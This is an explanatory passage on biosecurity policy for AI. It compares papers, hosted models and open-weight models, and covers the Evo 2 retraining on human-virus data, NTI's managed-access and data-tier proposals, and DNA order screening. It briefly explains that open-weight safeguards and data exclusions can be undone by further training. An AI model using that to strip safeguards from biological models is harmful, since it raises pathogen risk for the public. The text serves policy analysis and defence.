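A reviewer can read all of a paper before publication, so the H5N1 board could point to the details it wanted removed. A model answers questions that nobody has asked before, so no reviewer can read its answers in advance and remove the dangerous ones. It can also adapt an explanation when a user doesn't understand it, which probably lets more people use the knowledge.

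People who have a model's weights can also alter it. Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, whose developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from the training data. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 such viruses, and the altered model showed a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Excluding data is the nearest equivalent of redacting a paper, but it is easier to undo if the excluded data is available elsewhere.

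A developer can withdraw a model that people use only through an interface, but a journal cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have read.

| | Published paper | Model behind an interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers can check all of the content first** | Yes | No | No |
| **Gives answers to new questions** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Users can remove the safeguards** | There are none | Only by getting around them | Yes, by further training |
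| **The publisher can see how people use it** | Hardly at all | Yes, if it monitors requests | No |
| **The publisher can withdraw it** | No | Yes, but not the answers already given | No |

The rules for papers are therefore too strict for some models and too lenient for others. A developer can cautiously open access to a hosted model before settling every doubt, because it can correct some mistakes later. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities deserves more caution than publishing a paper, because the release is just as permanent and people can also question the model and improve it.

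### Managed access to biological models and data

Recent proposals would apply the lesson of the H5N1 case to specialised biological models, which predict or design things such as proteins and DNA sequences. In early 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published a framework for managed access. Under it, developers would leave low-risk models open and limit the most powerful ones to responsible researchers, with safeguards that users could not easily remove. Yassif, who has worked on these ideas with NTI, writes that the organisation will next define the risk tiers and build a platform to show how the system could work.

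Yassif also supports tiered access to the data that developers use to train such models. Researchers have called these tiers biosecurity data levels, after laboratory biosafety levels. Data about harmless organisms would presumably stay open. Some of the most sensitive data link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers fear models trained on such data could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens.

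Yassif would not try to remove information that is already public, because that would probably fail and could harm health research. Most of the data for future models do not exist yet, so research funders and laboratories could agree on access rules before the data are generated. Setting rules in advance is the main attraction of the idea, since the H5N1 board had to act after the work was done. Yassif acknowledges that nobody has settled how broad the controls must be or whether they should cover only human pathogens. Broad controls would burden many harmless projects, while narrow ones might miss data that become dangerous when combined.

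Managed access comes late for many existing models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how freely people could obtain it, which suggests that developers had not been matching access to risk.

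For tools that anyone can already download, the remaining safeguards lie outside the model. A person who designs a dangerous sequence still has to turn it into a living organism, and most people would have to order the DNA from a company to do that. In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for such orders. The government has since introduced a screening policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy covers only federally funded science.
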